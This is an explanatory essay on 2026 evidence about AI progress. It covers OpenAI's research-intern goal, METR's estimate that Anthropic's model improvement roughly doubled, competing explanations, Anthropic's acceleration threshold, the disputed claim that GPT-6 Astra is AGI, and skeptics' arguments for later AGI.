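OpenAI defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct its work and set the research priorities. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said that, by its own measurements, it had reached this goal. It met its target date, but it had also chosen the goal and the definition. In October its agents succeeded at only about a third of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its researchers gave them, so whether they qualify as interns depends on the success rate required.

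In 2025, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described the AI researcher planned for 2028 as a system that could deliver larger research projects autonomously. OpenAI now says it is "making strong progress" towards a model that can advance deep learning and alignment (making AI do what people intend), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Even if OpenAI succeeds, the system may not be AGI, because it could be excellent at AI research and poor at other work.

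A rough calculation shows how ambitious the second date is. Suppose the intern can handle tasks of 24 working hours and the researcher must handle projects of 1,000 hours, or about six months of work. Task length would then have to double 5.4 times in the 18 months between the goals, or once every 3.3 months. Doubling every four months would reach 1,000 hours in the summer of 2028, and doubling every seven months would reach it in late 2029. If the intern can handle tasks of 24 working hours, OpenAI's date is therefore only slightly earlier than the faster trend implies.

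### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

OpenAI measured its own progress, while METR's work at Anthropic gave outsiders a partial check. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's list of the data it received, which included scores for internal models, computation used in training, the efficiency of algorithms over time, headcount, staff surveys and spending on running AI agents. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

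METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare how fast Anthropic's models gained points before and after October 2025. An earlier estimate was that the rate after that date was about 1.7 times the old rate. Including three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026 raised the estimate to 1.9 times.

| Basis of the estimate | Rate compared with before |
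|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other choices of method and data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one method of analysis, so METR's own wider range is better to quote. The confidence interval also applies only to well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

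METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI, with a best guess of about 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Luisa Rodriguez, who presented the findings on an 80,000 Hours podcast, says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not, in METR's view, explain why it lasted. The acceleration also began at about the time Claude became able to write code alone for hours.

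Employees' estimates are much higher than METR's. The Indian Express reports that those using the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These answers came partly from informal polls on Slack. A large gain for individuals is compatible with a much smaller one for the company. Suppose half the time needed for a research advance goes on work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the other half on waiting for experiments that it can't speed up. The advance then takes ½ + ½ ÷ 12 = 0.54 of the original time, so research goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

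METR found no bottleneck in computation, data or algorithms that seemed likely to stop progress within a year. It isn't confident about this, because its view changed several times as it learned more. Readers can't check the finding, since Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

METR had given Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove anything not already public, and METR could disclose the removals and whether its findings depended on the removed material. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the supporting evidence that METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that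 the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might give competitors "a roadmap".

That is a reasonable excuse for secrecy, but it leaves the public with METR's judgement and only some of the reasons for it. The judgement has some value because Anthropic did not pay for it and METR's team had not expected much acceleration. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within the team.

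### Other explanations for the faster progress

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano suggest rising inputs as another possible explanation. A company that spends much more on computers and people should make faster progress even if AI does none of the research. But AI companies' inputs were also growing quickly before October 2025. If each doubling of inputs adds the same number of points to the index, inputs that double every year produce a steady rise. For the index to rise twice as fast, inputs would have to start doubling every six months.

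METR's finding on training computation rules out one version of this explanation. Staff, data or the computation used for experiments may still have grown faster, and the public report contains too little about these for outsiders to tell. The two explanations also overlap. If Anthropic gets its help from AI by running ever more agents, it has to pay for that help, which may grow more slowly once the budget does.

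Toby Ord reads the test scores differently. According to Rodriguez, he argues that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump, and that without the jump progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before. To use invented numbers, suppose the index used to rise by 10 points a year and then rose by 19 in a year. If 5 of those points came from the jump, the other 14 would be 1.4 times the old rate. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had already suggested that Mythos might reflect an increase in computation too large to sustain.

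Ord's adjustment is sensible, but earlier years had large training runs too, so he would need to remove any similar jumps from the old trend. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris adds that test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part of the analysis that Anthropic had left in.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, proposes an explanation that doesn't depend on one model. The best scores on the Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when OpenAI introduced reasoning models trained heavily with reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their scores sped up by about the same amount. Nobody credited coding agents with the first acceleration, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. Anthropic may therefore have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later.

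Epoch AI's data support part of this account. Reasoning models show both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast as that of other models. METR also accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, so the disagreement is over what has kept progress fast since then. The timing can't settle this, because reinforcement learning on programming tasks would raise a model's scores and make it a better research assistant at the same time.

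A better training method should produce a faster but steady rate of progress, while AI that speeds up its own development should make the rate keep rising. nostalgebraist sees a roughly straight line since the change, whereas METR thinks the acceleration may be increasing. A year of scores from one company is too little to decide between the two explanations. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, expected to cast doubt on METR's result when he tested it against public data. He was instead convinced that the acceleration was real, though its cause remains unknown.

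### Anthropic's threshold

The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters to Anthropic because its safety policy includes a threshold at which AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By that point, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its AI development more closely.

In the public version of an August 2026 report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). It gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also found it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*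 (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

According to Rodriguez, Anthropic later stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had crossed the threshold. It cited its current speed and what it expected from its next models, and said it was still considering the implications. Anthropic had a reason to understate its progress, because crossing the threshold would bring new obligations, though people often suspect AI companies of exaggerating. Its public statement was indeed more reassuring than its private one.

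### The claim that AGI has arrived

Greg Brockman said "we're there" when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI also said that Astra had saturated ARC-AGI-3. In that test, a system enters unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them. Since the system can't have memorised the games, a high score is better evidence of learning than a high exam score.

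On the same day, the same Astra model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software and 99.9% with the adapter. OpenAI designed the adapter's features, which manage what the model keeps in view during a long task. A person playing an unfamiliar game remembers what they tried ten minutes ago, so it seems fair to let a model do the same. But engineers built this form of memory, and a system that needs its memory designed for it may fail in a setting they didn't foresee. The lower score is the better basis for comparing models, while the higher one measures what OpenAI's whole product can do.

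ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. This fits the standard its co-founder François Chollet set out in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on the first ARC-AGI test using a great deal of computation. He wrote that AGI will be here when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard, mastering one test does not establish AGI until people have tried and failed to build another such test.

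Astra also falls short of the definition in OpenAI's charter, which covers most economically valuable work. OpenAI's agents still failed at most of the half-day research tasks its staff gave them in October, even though research with computers suits them better than most jobs do. Brockman was giving a personal opinion, and he could be right under a looser definition.

### Reasons for expecting AGI later

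LeCun repeated in September 2026 that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He thinks human-level intelligence requires a model of the physical world that lets a system predict the results of its actions and plan ahead, and that text can't supply such a model. He often compares the text used to train a large language model with what a four-year-old has seen. In about 16,000 waking hours, at two megabytes a second, the child's eyes have delivered about 10¹⁴ bytes, roughly as much data as all that text. Critics answer that most visual data is repetitive and that people born blind develop normal intelligence.

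LeCun also argues that errors accumulate. If a model has a 0.1% chance of going irretrievably wrong with each word, a 1,000-word answer has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of avoiding such an error, and longer answers have a much lower chance. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion holds only if the model can't notice and repair its mistakes. Claude's help in producing millions of lines of verified proof is strong evidence that models can do this where a program can check the work. It is much weaker evidence about planning in the physical world, where LeCun's case is stronger.

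In 2024 LeCun wrote that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", which overlaps with Hassabis's estimates at the time. He disagrees with the laboratories more about the method than about the date. He also has a commercial interest, since he left Meta to found a company that builds the kind of system he recommends.

Gary Marcus disputed in September 2026 that Astra was AGI. He has argued for years that language models are unreliable on cases unlike their training data and need to be combined with systems that handle explicit rules and facts. The success of systems that use Lean to check their proofs partly supports him, because they combine a language model with a formal tool. But he also dismissed as fantasy a forecast of mathematical progress that proved right. At the end of 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would do fewer than eight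 of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing 10,000 lines of code without bugs, writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, and translating published proofs into a form that a computer can check. AI systems now look close to translating proofs this way, but the quality of their writing is still in dispute.

In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving, estimated that AGI was about a decade away. He said agents could not yet learn continually from experience or use a computer well. He also thought reinforcement learning was wasteful, because it strengthens every step that led to a correct final answer, including the mistaken ones.

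His time at Tesla gave him another reason, which he calls the "march of nines". Going from 90% reliability to 99% takes about as much work as going from 99% to 99.9%, so an impressive demonstration may come years before a dependable product. If each step took two years, a system that was 90% reliable today would reach 99.99% in six. How much this matters depends on the task, since an error in a draft does far less harm than a driving error.

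In February 2026 Karpathy partly changed his view, writing that coding agents basically hadn't worked before December and basically had since. That counts against his low opinion of agents in October, but his points about continual learning and reliability don't depend on that opinion.

### Inside knowledge and commercial interest

Company staff know things that outsiders don't. Anthropic's acceleration is harder to see from its public models alone. thezvi notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing faster progress before METR confirmed it. Outside experts such as Ryan Greenblatt had expected much less. Dismissing the companies' statements as marketing would have led to a worse forecast for 2026 than believing them.

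The companies also gain when people believe their forecasts. Anthropic was preparing for what NDTV described as possibly the biggest share offering ever, and the company's value depends on how capable investors expect its models to become. Staff who own shares also benefit if that value rises. Their forecasts may still be right, but this interest makes them less persuasive when they come without published evidence. Statements in a share filing deserve somewhat more trust than remarks in an interview, because investors can sue if a filing contains false statements.

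Some insiders use their short timelines to argue for slowing down. In an essay on 12 September, while METR was still at Anthropic, Amodei urged developers to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI, Musk's company, supported the call, according to The Indian Express, while Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. Asking for restraint suggests that these leaders care about more than sales, though a cynic could answer that a warning also advertises the product and that a slowdown would suit companies already in the lead. Anthropic, Amodei's company, was meanwhile improving its models at about twice its former rate. His essay is good evidence that he believes progress is fast, but weaker evidence of its actual speed.

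Inside knowledge is also less useful the further a prediction gets from the models. An AI company's chief executive can learn a good deal about the next model from test results, but very little about how quickly hospitals, builders and governments will change the way they work. Amodei has said that AI could raise economic growth to 10% or 15% a year. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in capabilities is already happening but consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4% or 5% is more reasonable, and point out that Anthropic's own economic model reaches double digits only in its "extreme" scenario.
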